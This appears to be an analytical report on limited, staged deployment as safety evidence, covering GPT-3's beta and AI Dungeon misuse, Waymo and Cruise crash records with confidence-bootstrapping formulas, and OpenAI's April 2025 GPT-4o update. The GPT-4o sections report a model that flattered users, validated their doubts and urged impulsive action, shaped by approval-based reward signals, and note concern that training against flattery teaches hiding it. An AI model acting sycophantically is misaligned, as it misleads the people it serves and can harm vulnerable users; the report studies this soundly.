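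OpenAI gave only approved customers access to the GPT-3 API. The companies that tried it before launch included Reddit, Quizlet and the chatbot maker Replika, according to VentureBeat. Before releasing a product to the public, a customer had to go through a review in which OpenAI asked what the application was for, who would use it, how risky it was and how the customer planned to deal with misuse. The reviewers worried most about open-ended products that generated any amount of text from any prompt. Customers could reassure them by filtering the output, limiting its length or having a person check it. OpenAI also set usage quotas and reserved the right to end access for harassment, spam, radicalisation or astroturfing (faking grassroots support).

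Outside researchers had a harder time. OpenAI started its academic programme with a very small number of them while tens of thousands had applied.

Reviewing applications tests what a customer intends to do, but finding out what its users do takes monitoring. In the best-documented case from the beta, the monitoring came late. Wired's *It Began as an AI-Fueled Dungeon Game. It Got Much Darker* (2021) describes the case of AI Dungeon, a text adventure game from a startup called Latitude, in which the player types an action and the model writes what happens next. The game launched in December 2019 on GPT-2 and moved to GPT-3 in July 2020. OpenAI required most customers to filter out sexual and hateful text but exempted Latitude. In April 2021, OpenAI said, a new monitoring system revealed that some players were getting the game to write sexual stories about children.

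OpenAI had approved Latitude, but nobody had vetted its more than 20,000 daily players. Because these players were something like the general public, the beta was much more informative than its short customer list suggests, but the restriction also limited the harm less than it appeared to.

Players had complained publicly since the game's early months, when it still ran on GPT-2, that it would write children into sexual scenes. Those months began a few weeks after OpenAI said it had found no strong evidence of misuse. GPT-3 then ran in the game for about nine months before OpenAI acted.

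Latitude's own account, AI Dungeon's *OpenAI and Filters*, differs in two ways. Latitude says that it noticed such stories itself in early 2021 and raised the matter with OpenAI. It also says that many players were not to blame, because both Latitude's fine-tuning text and OpenAI's underlying model contained unsafe material. The game therefore sometimes produced forbidden content unprompted, and some players lost their accounts over passages they had not written. Simply counting blocked stories would have treated these accidental failures as misuse.

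The discovery led OpenAI to tighten its content policy, according to Latitude, and to require the company to use OpenAI's filter. Latitude's own hurried filter had worked poorly, and players complained that even the phrase "8-year-old laptop" could trigger it. Latitude's staff also began reading flagged private stories, but stopped in August 2021 after players objected.

OpenAI (2021) dropped the waiting list on 18 November 2021, 17 months after the beta began. It credited better safeguards, including a free content filter, and continued to review applications before they launched. In the same announcement, it banned adult content because its system could not reliably tell harmful material from acceptable material. Widening access while narrowing the permitted uses is a sensible way to act on what a trial has shown. Outsiders can see that the beta changed the rules, but they cannot tell whether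 it affected the opening date, because OpenAI gave no error rate for the filter and no standard that the safeguards had to meet before it dropped the list.

### What OpenAI said it had learned

OpenAI's central claim in *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (March 2022) was that deployment had taught it far more about safety and misuse than research alone could have.

Before the beta, OpenAI had worried mainly about influence operations, in which a government or political group spreads misleading content while hiding its role. For Codex, a related model that writes code, it had also expected people to try to make malware. It built its usage rules and detection systems around these fears. It then caught "hundreds of actors" trying to misuse GPT-3 for a much wider range of purposes, such as role-playing racist fantasies and promoting dubious medical products through spam.

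OpenAI listed spam among its concerns in February 2019 and again when it announced the API. It says that it did not foresee some of the misuse, and that it foresaw other kinds but did not expect them to be so common. The underestimates are more interesting, because a group of experts can quickly list the possible kinds of misuse but can only guess how common each will be.

The limit on text length is the clearest case of limited deployment changing a decision. OpenAI capped how much GPT-3 could write at once because past influence operations had relied on people writing long misleading articles. It then ran a pilot with a small number of customers to find out when it could allow longer text, and found that the caps had little effect on violations of its policies. OpenAI came to suspect that short posts boosting misleading content were the bigger danger. The pilot corrected a plausible theory,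 but customers chosen for a pilot are unlikely to include a propaganda agency. The result is therefore better evidence that the caps were failing to stop everyday violations than that long propaganda was harmless.

OpenAI also admitted to mistakes. It had thought of GPT-3 as a research project, so it filtered toxic material out of the training data less aggressively than it might have. It was also slow to deal with some kinds of misuse for which it had no clear policy. Standard academic tests often did not reflect the problems it saw in practice, so it built its own tests and classifiers, and used the classifiers to clean the training data for later models.

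This is the strongest early evidence that real use can reveal facts that tests miss, but outsiders could check very little of it. OpenAI reported "hundreds of actors" without saying out of how many. In November 2021, it said that tens of thousands of developers were using its platform. If "hundreds" meant 300, the rate of attempted misuse would be 1% among 30,000 developers, but 0.01% among three million people using those developers' products. OpenAI also did not explain what it counted as an actor, over what period it counted them, or how many it thought it had missed. It wrote that it was exploring ways to share statistics on safety incidents that year. In June 2022, it published best practices that told developers to disclose what they learned about misuse, but its own regular reports on the subject came later.

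There is some corroboration for the 2022 account. GMX's *Former OpenAI product safety lead concerned about ChatGPT introducing erotic content* reports that Steven Adler, who wrote the account with seven others, said after leaving OpenAI that his team had found in 2021 that an uncomfortable amount of GPT-3's traffic was turning into sexual fantasies. Adler was criticising the company by then, which makes his agreement more persuasive, but he is not an independent witness to his own work. The closest thing to an outside measurement came from a security flaw that exposed AI Dungeon's private stories. A player who downloaded several hundred thousand of them told Wired that 31% of a sample of 188,000 contained words suggesting sexually explicit content. Most of that may have been legal fiction about adults, but it gives a share and a sample size, which is more than OpenAI published about misuse.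 The 2022 account does not mention AI Dungeon.

It is reasonable to believe OpenAI's claim that people misused GPT-3 in ways the company had not prepared for, since it had little to gain by admitting this and the AI Dungeon affair supports the claim. But a safety case needs estimates of how often people attempt misuse and how often the protections fail, and nobody outside the company could have made either estimate from OpenAI's account.

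### From the same model to the next one

In 2022 OpenAI was making the usual case for limited deployment, that lessons from a model's first users can guide the wider release of that same model.

OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025) makes a broader argument for iterative deployment. It says OpenAI now expects progress towards artificial general intelligence, AI that can match people at most mental work, to be continuous rather than a sudden jump. If so, it argues, developers make the next system safe by learning from the current one, and deployment "aids rather than opposes safety". Iterative deployment would also give society time to adapt and let people enjoy the benefits. The argument doesn't depend on a small trial group, and the paper mentions restricting a model to trusted users only as something OpenAI may do in future if the risks grow too large.

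The change matters because lessons now have to carry over between models as well as between groups of users. Robert Trager of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative told Nolan that iterative deployment works best when releases are frequent and the changes between them are minor, and he doubted that OpenAI's future systems would differ so little. OpenAI itself conceded part of this point, calling insights from earlier models "useful but not definitive".

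OpenAI's own history supports Trager's position more than the company's. OpenAI studied GPT-2 for nine months with a focus on disinformation and kept that focus for GPT-3, then found that the defences it had built for the new model were aimed at the wrong risks. Early complaints about AI Dungeon suggest that better monitoring of GPT-2 might have given more warning. But OpenAI could not monitor copies that people had downloaded, and GPT-3's much greater ability brought in new customers with new purposes.

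The 2025 statement also reopened the argument about GPT-2 by describing OpenAI's decision to withhold the model as an example of "outsized caution" from a time when it expected a sudden leap. Miles Brundage, who had worked on the GPT-2 release and later led OpenAI's policy research, objected that the release had been iterative deployment all along, with lessons shared at each step, and that nobody had been cautious because they expected a sudden leap. The record supports his account of events from May 2019 onwards, but in February 2019 OpenAI had not published a plan for a staged release.

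Brundage's more serious complaint was about the burden of proof. He read the statement as treating safety concerns as alarmist unless someone produces overwhelming evidence of imminent danger, and called that "a very dangerous mentality for advanced AI systems". A safety case instead puts the burden on the developer. If critics must prove danger, the finding of "no strong evidence of misuse" from the GPT-2 release is a reason to go ahead, but a developer who must prove safety would still have to show how hard anyone had looked for misuse.

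Others were harsher. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on the dangers of AI, called OpenAI's approach "reckless experimenting on the public". The psychologist Gary Marcus called it an excuse to release products without first testing them properly in isolation. These objections are stronger against wide releases such as ChatGPT than against a small beta, but the 2025 statement defends both kinds of release with the same principle.

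By July 2026 OpenAI had moved back towards its earlier position. In *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), written after a trial among its own staff, it stated that tests before release must be combined with "limited, monitored deployment and the ability to intervene, pause, or roll back", and that lessons from the limited stage should improve the tests and safeguards before access expands. This improves on the 2025 statement because it restores the small initial group of users and adds the power to stop a deployment, which OpenAI never had over GPT-2. It still leaves the company to judge which problems should stop an expansion and how much trouble-free use is enough to allow one.

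## Driverless taxis: a safety record built by gradual expansion

The public evidence on driverless taxis is much better than what OpenAI published about GPT-3, which didn't let outsiders work out a misuse rate. American operators must report their crashes to the federal government, and Waymo, Alphabet's driverless car company, also publishes how far its cars have driven in each city. By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Driverless taxis are probably the best example of limited deployment producing safety evidence that outsiders can check, although the evidence took years to gather and still doesn't establish how often the cars kill people.

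### Why test drives could not settle the question

Ideally, developers would have proved their cars safe before carrying passengers. In *Driving to Safety*, a RAND Corporation report, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated how much test driving that would take. American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To claim with 95% confidence that its cars are at least as safe, a developer would need to drive them about 275 million miles without a death (by the rule of three, 3 divided by the death rate). That would take a hundred cars, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour, about 12.5 years, and a single death would increase the miles required. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet. Google's self-driving project, which later became Waymo, had driven 1.3 million miles by 2015.

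Proving that a car is better than human drivers is harder still. The RAND method requires about 5 billion miles to show a 20% improvement, and *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) calculates that a car that good would kill about 43 people over that distance.

Injury rates are easier to test, because human drivers cause about 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles. Four million miles without an injury would be enough to show that driverless cars match that rate. But Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not demonstrate safety in terms of deaths, and that developers would need other methods.

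### Bootstrapping confidence

*Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) proposes a more modest goal than knowing the death rate over 275 million miles. A company that wants to run one test car for a month only needs to be confident enough about that month, and a clean month then justifies a longer or larger trial. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) had suggested the same for aircraft, with enough confidence at certification to cover perhaps a small fleet's first six months of operation.

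The method is a form of Bayesian inference, which starts from a prior degree of belief and updates it as evidence comes in. Normally an assessor must estimate the probability of every possible failure rate, and few people could defend those estimates. In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor estimates only *P*, the probability that the system has no dangerous faults, and assumes the worst about everything else.

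Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, give the formula. Suppose the system either has no dangerous faults, with probability *P*, or has a chance *q* of an accident on each trip. After *m* trips without an accident, the probability that the next *n* trips will also be clean is

[*P* + (1 − *P*)(1 − *q*)ᵐ⁺ⁿ] ÷ [*P* + (1 − *P*)(1 − *q*)ᵐ]

The numerator is the chance that past and future trips are all crash-free, and the denominator is the chance that the past trips are. Nobody knows *q*, so the method uses whichever value makes the answer lowest. This worst case is a car just safe enough to have got through the trial by luck, because a very dangerous car would already have crashed and a car with a tiny *q* would rarely crash in future.

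Suppose the prior probability that the car is not faulty is 80%, and the future period is three times as long as the past one. The worst *q* gives a faulty car about a 61% chance of completing the trial without an accident. The probability of no accident in the future period is then (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.61⁴) ÷ (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.61), or about 90%. A developer that accepts a 10% risk of an accident can therefore plan three times as much driving as it has already done safely.

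Bishop and colleagues apply these numbers to a test fleet that starts with one car:

| Month | Cars | Clean vehicle-months so far | Further vehicle-months allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 12 |
| 3 | 9 | 13 | 39 |

If the fleet then stays at nine cars, it will use up the 39 vehicle-months in about 4.3 months. With a prior of 67% instead of 80%, the developer could plan only as much driving as it had already done.

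The formula does not justify the first month, because before there is any clean record it guarantees only the prior, 80%, which is below the 90% standard. Somebody has to accept that month based on simulations and track tests. A real driverless car is also unlikely to be entirely free of faults, so the 80% in the example is confidence that the car has at most one accident per 100 million kilometres. Bishop and colleagues treat that rate as good enough for the first 100 vehicle-months, or a million kilometres, because it adds at most about 1% to the risk.

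A growing fleet also uses up its allowance quickly. In another of their examples, five vehicles run safely for 24 months, which supports five times as much further operation at 95% confidence. Those five vehicles would take ten years to use up that allowance. If the operator adds ten vehicles a month, it lasts only about ten months. Adding three a month for the first year extends this to about 15 months. The calculation can therefore help an operator decide how fast to expand.

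The method works only if neither the car nor its surroundings change for the worse, and a single accident erases the confidence gained so far. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) examines how much a failure-free record in one setting can raise confidence in another. In its example, a car has completed 200 scenarios in the new setting without failure. Adding 1,000 failure-free scenarios from the old setting raises confidence from 84% to 90%, but the benefit levels off as more old scenarios are added, and scenarios from the new setting count for more.

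### How Waymo widened its service

Waymo started with trained operators behind the wheel. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) covers 6.1 million miles driven this way, enough to detect moderate or large differences in the rate of minor collisions. Waymo removed the operators gradually. Waymo (2023) reported two collisions serious enough for a police report in its first million miles without them. The service then grew from 10,000 rides a week in May 2023 to 250,000 in April 2025, according to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*.

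New cities now go through similar steps in months. According to Waymo's descriptions of its 2026 launches, the cars first drive with a specialist on board. They then carry employees only, with nobody at the wheel, followed by members of the public from an interest list, and finally anyone who downloads the app. In Dallas, nearly 150,000 people from the list rode between February and August 2026. Waymo still hadn't begun driverless tests on the city's freeways when it opened the service there to everyone. It let teenagers ride in Phoenix before testing teen rides with a few families in Nashville, then opened the Nashville service to anyone aged 13 to 17 with a link to a parent's or guardian's account. Waymo has also put specialists back on board for a new model of car.

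Waymo has limited the weather its taxis face mostly through its choice of cities. None of the cities in its safety data gets much snow, but in July 2026 the company said it would soon start driverless operation in Denver. The 92 million miles it has driven in Phoenix provide very little evidence about how safely its taxis will drive on snowy streets in Denver.

Limiting where the cars drive avoids much of the sampling objection, because Waymo chose its roads and first riders but not the other drivers, cyclists and pedestrians. A car carrying a Waymo employee across Dallas meets the same traffic as one carrying a stranger, though employees may travel at different times or to different places. By contrast, a developer that gives a chatbot to vetted users has selected almost everyone the chatbot will interact with.

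Waymo says it decides whether to release a new version using a safety case and acceptance criteria that it has published, rather than the crash record alone. It says it checks the crash record after release to see whether this process worked. That order is sensible because a version has no crash record until it is on the road.

### The crash record

The latest peer-reviewed comparison, which Kusano and colleagues published in 2025, covers 56.7 million driverless miles and eleven types of crash. Waymo's summary reports 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections than human drivers would have had over the same distance. Crashes that injured pedestrians were down 92%, while those that injured cyclists and those that injured motorcyclists were each down 82%. The study also found 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries.

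Waymo has since applied the same methods to nearly five times as many miles. For its human benchmark, it uses police-reported crashes and total mileage for passenger vehicles in the same counties, leaves out freeways, and gives more weight to the areas where its own cars drive most. It counts every crash, regardless of fault. The intervals below are based on the crash counts and assume the human rate is exact. This assumption has little effect on the sampling error because human drivers cover so many more miles.

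| Crashes to June 2026 | Expected of human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Injury, vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% | 94–98% |
| Injury, front-to-rear | 169 | 88 | 48% | 36–58% |
| Injury to a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% | 84–97% |
| Injury to a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% | 74–94% |
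| Injury to a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | 82% | 63–92% |

The effects are large, and chance cannot plausibly explain them. A biased benchmark is the more serious worry. Waymo assumes that people fail to report 32% of injury crashes to the police, and raises the human rate to match. Without that correction, the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74%. Waymo makes no such correction for serious injuries, so that comparison is, if anything, biased against Waymo.

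Some critics would prefer a tougher benchmark, since this one includes drunk drivers and old cars. Waymo itself wrote in *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) that it wanted to measure its cars against "a nominal safe driver". Insurance data partly address the concern about old cars. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study of 25.3 million Waymo miles, which found 92% fewer bodily injury claims than for the overall driving population and 90% fewer than for the latest generation of human-driven cars. Waymo helped with that study too, but anyone can download the company's mileage and crash lists and repeat its main calculations, and the crash reports come from filings that federal law requires.

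*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) looks at every company that files such reports. It has no mileage data, so it can compare only the mix of crash types, but the result fits Waymo's finding that intersection crashes have fallen more than crashes overall.

Waymo's rate of injury crashes carried over from city to city much better than its advantage over human drivers. Its rate ranges only from 0.52 per million miles in Austin to 0.86 in Los Angeles, while the human benchmark ranges from 1.95 in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco. Someone who had seen only the San Francisco figures would have expected Waymo's rate in Los Angeles to be 90% below the human benchmark, but it is 65% below.

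### What is still too rare to measure

Waymo's total is now almost exactly the 275 million miles in the RAND calculation, but that calculation assumes no deaths. At the 2013 national rate, human drivers would have had about three deaths over Waymo's distance. Cars only as safe as human drivers would have no deaths over that distance about 5% of the time, and at most one about 21% of the time. So a single death would leave it unclear whether Waymo's cars have a lower death rate than human drivers, even if they were in fact much safer.

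Waymo says it has driven too few miles for a statistically significant result on deaths, and it doesn't report deaths separately. The national death rate is a poor benchmark for city streets because it includes freeways and country roads. The fall in serious injuries makes a fall in deaths likely but doesn't prove it. Waymo also simulated its software in reconstructions of real fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These results are encouraging, but they cover only crashes that people cause, and driverless cars may have fatal crashes of other kinds.

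The record has other gaps. Waymo leaves freeways out of the comparison because it has driven too few miles on them. Analysts have pointed out that the cars drove only on urban roads that Waymo had mapped beforehand (Quartz, 2026). Waymo also pools data from many versions of its software, so if a new version were somewhat worse, the good record of older ones could make that hard to detect for a while.

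### What happened at Cruise

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, ran driverless taxis in San Francisco at the same time as Waymo. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) compared the two companies with human ride-hail drivers in the city. Waymo, with about a million driverless miles, crashed less often per mile than those drivers. Cruise, with about three-quarters of a million, crashed significantly more often than they did under both its pilot and deployment permits. Limited service had therefore produced a measurable warning, but the comparison came out five months after the collision that ended Cruise's service.

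On 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian and fled, and a Cruise car then ran over the woman and pinned her. The car failed to detect her underneath it. It tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet at 7 miles per hour, according to Mission Local's (2023) report on findings by California's Department of Motor Vehicles. Pulling over after a collision is normally sensible, so a tester might easily have overlooked this case. Supporters of limited deployment hope to find such unexpected failures while a fleet is small.

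Cruise met the DMV the next day. The DMV said Cruise did not disclose the dragging and that the department learned of it only from another government agency. Cruise said it had shown officials the full video several times. The company then hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate. According to Fortune (2024), the firm found that Cruise had meant to play the whole video at its meetings with regulators, but connection problems sometimes prevented it from doing so. Nobody from Cruise said aloud that the car had dragged the woman. The company's email to the DMV, which Vice obtained, mentioned only an "impact" with the pedestrian.

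As the law scholar Smith (2024) points out, Cruise described the dragging in its 30-day report to the federal road safety agency. The law firm Quinn Emanuel still called the company's approach to disclosure "passive, nontransparent". This criticism is more believable because the firm was working for Cruise and General Motors, but Smith notes that the firm's report leaves out General Motors' internal discussions.

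The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, and Cruise says the order cited the failure to disclose. The company stopped driverless service nationwide. General Motors ended its funding for Cruise's robotaxi work in December 2024.

Under the bootstrapping method, a serious accident after so few miles should destroy confidence, so the suspension was reasonable on statistical grounds alone. But a regulator can apply that rule only if it learns of the accident. If a company can leave a serious event out of its record, the formula will support a larger fleet. California had some protection because Cruise dealt with several agencies, and one of them told the DMV.

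The injured woman was also not a Cruise customer. Passengers choose to ride in a driverless car, but a pedestrian has no say in whether an operator accepts a 10% risk of an accident next month.

### Why the method may not carry over to language models

The dangers a driverless taxi meets in traffic are mostly not deliberate. In 6.1 million miles with trained operators, Waymo's software ran into the back of another vehicle only once, in a simulation of what would have happened without the operator. The other driver had cut in and immediately braked, apparently on purpose. Unlike such drivers, people who jailbreak language models spend weeks looking for faults in the software and then publish instructions, so a protection that has held for a year can fail the next day. Bootstrapping assumes that future trips will resemble past ones, which a determined attacker tries to prevent.

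A driverless taxi company can easily count miles and will notice most crashes. Sessions with a language model vary much more than miles do, from a request for a recipe to hours of programming. Successful misuse can also look like ordinary use, in which case the developer counts the session as harmless. Waymo must report even minor contact that causes damage, whereas OpenAI could choose what to publish about the misuse of GPT-3.

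Human drivers also give the public a rough idea of what "safe enough" means. Doctors can provide the same kind of benchmark in Utah's prescribing trials. It is hard to think of an equivalent for a model that might help someone make a biological weapon, because people succeed at this too rarely for anyone to compare success rates with and without the model.

The most important difference is the size of the worst accident. A car crash usually hurts a few people, and although the same software fault could cause crashes in many cars, Waymo can take its fleet off the road after the first few. A single misuse of a very capable model might kill thousands, and the bootstrapping formula helps little with harm on that scale. When prior confidence that the model has no dangerous fault is already high, a clean period reduces the worst-case risk for the next period of the same length only about fourfold.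 To get that risk below one in ten million, the example threshold for a catastrophe from Buhl and colleagues, a developer would have to begin the trial with no more than four chances in ten million that the model had a dangerous fault. Nearly all of its confidence would therefore have to come from evidence other than the trial.

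## GPT-4o in April 2025: a limited test that missed the failure

A chatbot's developer has to decide what counts as a failure before a trial can find one, whereas a driverless taxi company already knows to count crashes. In April 2025, OpenAI tested a new version of GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, on a small share of its users. They liked it, so OpenAI released it to everyone, but three days later the company began withdrawing it because it flattered people excessively.

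OpenAI has not published how many people took part in the trial or how it chose them, but it describes them only as users and does not mention vetting. The sampling objection therefore explains little of the trial's failure, which resulted from what OpenAI measured and how it weighed the results.

### Release and rollback

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the longer of the company's two accounts. Users complained right away. When one user jokingly proposed a café for soggy cereal, ChatGPT answered that the plan had potential. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report this exchange in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees.

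Late on Sunday, OpenAI tried to reduce the flattery by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. On Monday 28 April it started restoring the previous version of the model, which took about a day. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) reports that free users had the old version back by 29 April and that paying users were due to follow later that day. OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

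Researchers call this behaviour sycophancy, meaning that a model tells people what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or good advice. OpenAI said the update also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

The rollback removed only the worst of the sycophancy, because OpenAI went back to a version from late March that its chief executive, Sam Altman, had also called too sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the company didn't want to lose that version's gains in maths, science and coding. They found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, including nine who went to hospital and three who died. The withdrawn update was live for only a few days, so it can't account for most of these cases, and we can't tell from a list of cases how many of the people would have had a crisis anyway.

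### What changed in training

OpenAI trains its chat models partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes replies, several "reward signals" score them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of reply more likely. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also included fresher data and changes to memory.

Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Testing the changes separately could not reveal this combined effect. OpenAI had first given a simpler explanation, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

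### The checks before release

| Check | What OpenAI examined | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Answers to fixed sets of prompts on maths, coding, chat and personality | Generally good |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly direct harm by malicious users, plus answers on topics such as suicide and health | Among the best-scoring candidates |
| Expert testers | How the model felt in conversation | Some said it felt slightly off |
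| A/B test | Thumbs up or down, preferences between replies, and patterns of use | Favourable |

An A/B test gives some users a new version and compares them with users who still have the old one. In the GPT-4o test, users preferred the new version's replies and were more likely to come back daily, four employees told the New York Times.

None of these checks measured sycophancy. OpenAI could have foreseen the problem, since its published rules for model behaviour discouraged sycophancy and Anthropic had built a test for it in 2022. The case is weak support for the idea that only real use can reveal such faults, because a test before release could probably have caught this one if OpenAI had made it part of the release process.

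The accounts differ on how clearly the experts warned OpenAI. OpenAI says its hands-on testers didn't explicitly flag sycophancy and that some worried more about tone and style. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found the model too eager to validate users, and three employees said the team had set up a chat channel to discuss sycophancy. If the employees are right, the company had a fairly specific warning. Either way, OpenAI knew some experts were uneasy and launched because of positive signals from users.

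### Why more users would not have helped

An A/B test is a good way to find out which of two versions people prefer. If 100,000 people each choose between two replies, the margin of error on the share preferring the new model's reply is about 0.3 percentage points. With ten million people, it is about 0.03. But that share doesn't measure how often the model flattered anyone. If people like flattery, a larger trial only makes the developer more certain that users prefer the new model.

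OpenAI had a reasonable sample of users but recorded the wrong outcome, so choosing the users more carefully would not have helped. The developer in the invented example made a different mistake, which was to give its chatbot only to well-behaved users.

The trial also judged the model partly on thumbs-up data, which had been part of the update's training signal. Any behaviour that won approval in training was therefore likely to win it again in the trial. A useful check needs some measure that training has not already raised.

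Averages can also hide harm to a small share of users. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report a later OpenAI estimate that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. That would be about 70 people in a trial of 100,000. Even if the new model harmed all 70, the average rating would barely move, and it might rise if they enjoyed the conversations. In March, before the trial, Altman and other leaders had received what were in effect reports of the failure, but these were easy to mistake for praise because they came as emails from people who said ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. OpenAI's investigators were then looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, and did not yet search conversations for signs of distress.

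### Do people really prefer flattery?

The explanation so far assumes that flattery raises approval. The Korean article *AI 아첨이란 무엇인가* (Lee, 2026) describes the best evidence for this, an experiment with 2,405 people that Stanford researchers published in *Science*. After one conversation with a flattering AI about a personal conflict, people were more certain that they were right and less willing to apologise or make up with the other person. They also trusted the AI more and were more eager to use it again. The flattering chatbot would therefore have scored higher in a trial that measured only trust and repeat use, even though it gave worse advice.

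By contrast, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) found in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* that making a chatbot more sycophantic lowered its ratings for usefulness by 0.07 points and for enjoyment by 0.03 points. The 1,500 participants made a series of decisions, such as how to invest money or how much to give away, and could consult the chatbot on some of them. They were also 1.5 percentage points less likely to want the more sycophantic version again, though that result was only marginally significant. The normal chatbot already leaned towards the user's view, so people may like some flattery but tire of more. They may also want flattery more after a quarrel than when choosing investments.

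Some doubt remains about why OpenAI's trial users preferred the new model. The update also aimed to improve science, coding and memory, and users may have liked those changes and only tolerated the flattery. OpenAI has not published a test that separates the two effects. The trial was misleading either way, because better answers and more flattering ones can both raise a single approval score.

If users really did prefer the model, the backlash after release probably came partly from OpenAI's most vocal users, since a majority can mildly prefer something that a minority hates. People could also compare notes online and easily see that ChatGPT was flattering everyone, which they had no way to report with a thumbs-down button.

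### Should the testers have won?

Commenting on OpenAI's second account, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) thought the company's biggest mistake was overriding its experts' "vibe checks" on the basis of automated evaluations and A/B tests. OpenAI agreed that it had made the wrong decision.

This is easier to say in hindsight. Experienced testers may feel that something is slightly off about many models that turn out fine, and OpenAI has not published how often that happens. If they object to half of all updates, blocking a launch each time could delay many good ones.

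But OpenAI could have used the experts' complaint to decide what to look for in the trial, which would have been less disruptive than blocking the launch. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10% of the old model's replies were sycophantic and 20% of the new model's were. Graders who read 300 random replies from each would find a statistically significant difference about 93% of the time. The trial had almost certainly produced enough conversations for this, but someone would have had to define sycophancy and read them.

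### Did OpenAI's changes work?

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process, improve its A/B tests and give more weight to expert testers. It also said it would treat problems such as deception, unreliability and bad personality as grounds to block a launch, even when A/B tests looked good. In some cases it would add an "alpha" phase, in which users who opted in could try a model and comment on it before launch.

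Volunteers for an alpha phase would be unrepresentative, since people who sign up to test chatbots are probably more alert than most to a chatbot's faults. This would matter if OpenAI used their comments to estimate how many people a fault affects, but it matters little for discovering a fault, because one user who can describe the flattery is enough. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* for the following year mention no such phase, though the company may have run one without announcing it there.

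The best evidence of improvement comes from GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as the default in August 2025. This time OpenAI measured sycophancy directly, both in offline tests and in a random sample of replies from early A/B tests. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports these results, where lower scores are better:

| Measurement | GPT-4o | GPT-5 main model |
|---|---|---|
| Offline sycophancy score | 0.145 | 0.052 |
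| Sycophantic replies in A/B tests, free users | baseline | 69% fewer |
| Sycophantic replies in A/B tests, paying users | baseline | 75% fewer |

This was a much better trial than April's because it measured sycophancy directly, but OpenAI didn't publish the underlying rates. A 69% fall would leave about 3% of replies sycophantic if the old rate was 10%, but about 12% if it was 40%. OpenAI had also used a sycophancy score as a reward signal in training. If it used similar graders in the trial, the trial would have missed the same kinds of flattery that training missed. *GPT-5s Are Alive*, a commentary on the launch, calls the change a large short-term improvement but raises the concern that training against one obvious behaviour teaches a model to hide it better.

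An outside audit, *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), supports the claim that GPT-5 improved. It found less sycophancy and more pushback in ChatGPT-5 than in ChatGPT-4o, but still nearly one sycophantic behaviour per turn. The audit also found that GPT-5's behaviour on the developers' interface in October was the complete reverse of what another group had reported in August. A good test result before launch may therefore soon be out of date.

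After users found GPT-5 too formal, OpenAI made it warmer and said that internal tests showed no rise in sycophancy, according to a notice quoted in *Mob Rule and Sycophancy*. It gave no figures, but it had tested for sycophancy this time, which it had not done in April. In October 2025 OpenAI also added tests for emotional reliance on the chatbot. In May it had said that its research on emotional reliance was not yet part of its release checks.

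By 2026 there was less public information about sycophancy itself. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026), which covers the model that became ChatGPT's default that May, gives no sycophancy score. It does report that online experiments found no increase in undesirable replies about self-harm, mental health or emotional reliance.

OpenAI's promise to block launches faced a harder test in August. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) reports that in simulated conversations designed to be difficult, the share of replies that broke its self-harm policy rose from 3.3% with the June model to 9.9% with the new one, a statistically significant difference. Online experiments showed no increase, and OpenAI launched the model, saying, as it had in May, that it would monitor the results and investigate the disparity.

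This decision somewhat resembles the one in April 2025, because OpenAI again gave a reassuring result from real users more weight than a worrying test result. It was more defensible, because the online experiment measured harmful replies instead of approval, and the new model still did better in the simulations than the May model. But OpenAI didn't say how large the experiment was. Suppose that one in 100,000 conversations with the old model contains a harmful reply about self-harm, and that the new model doubles that rate. In a trial with a million conversations on each model, the expected number of such replies would be 10 from the old model and 20 from the new one, and the difference would be statistically significant less than half the time.

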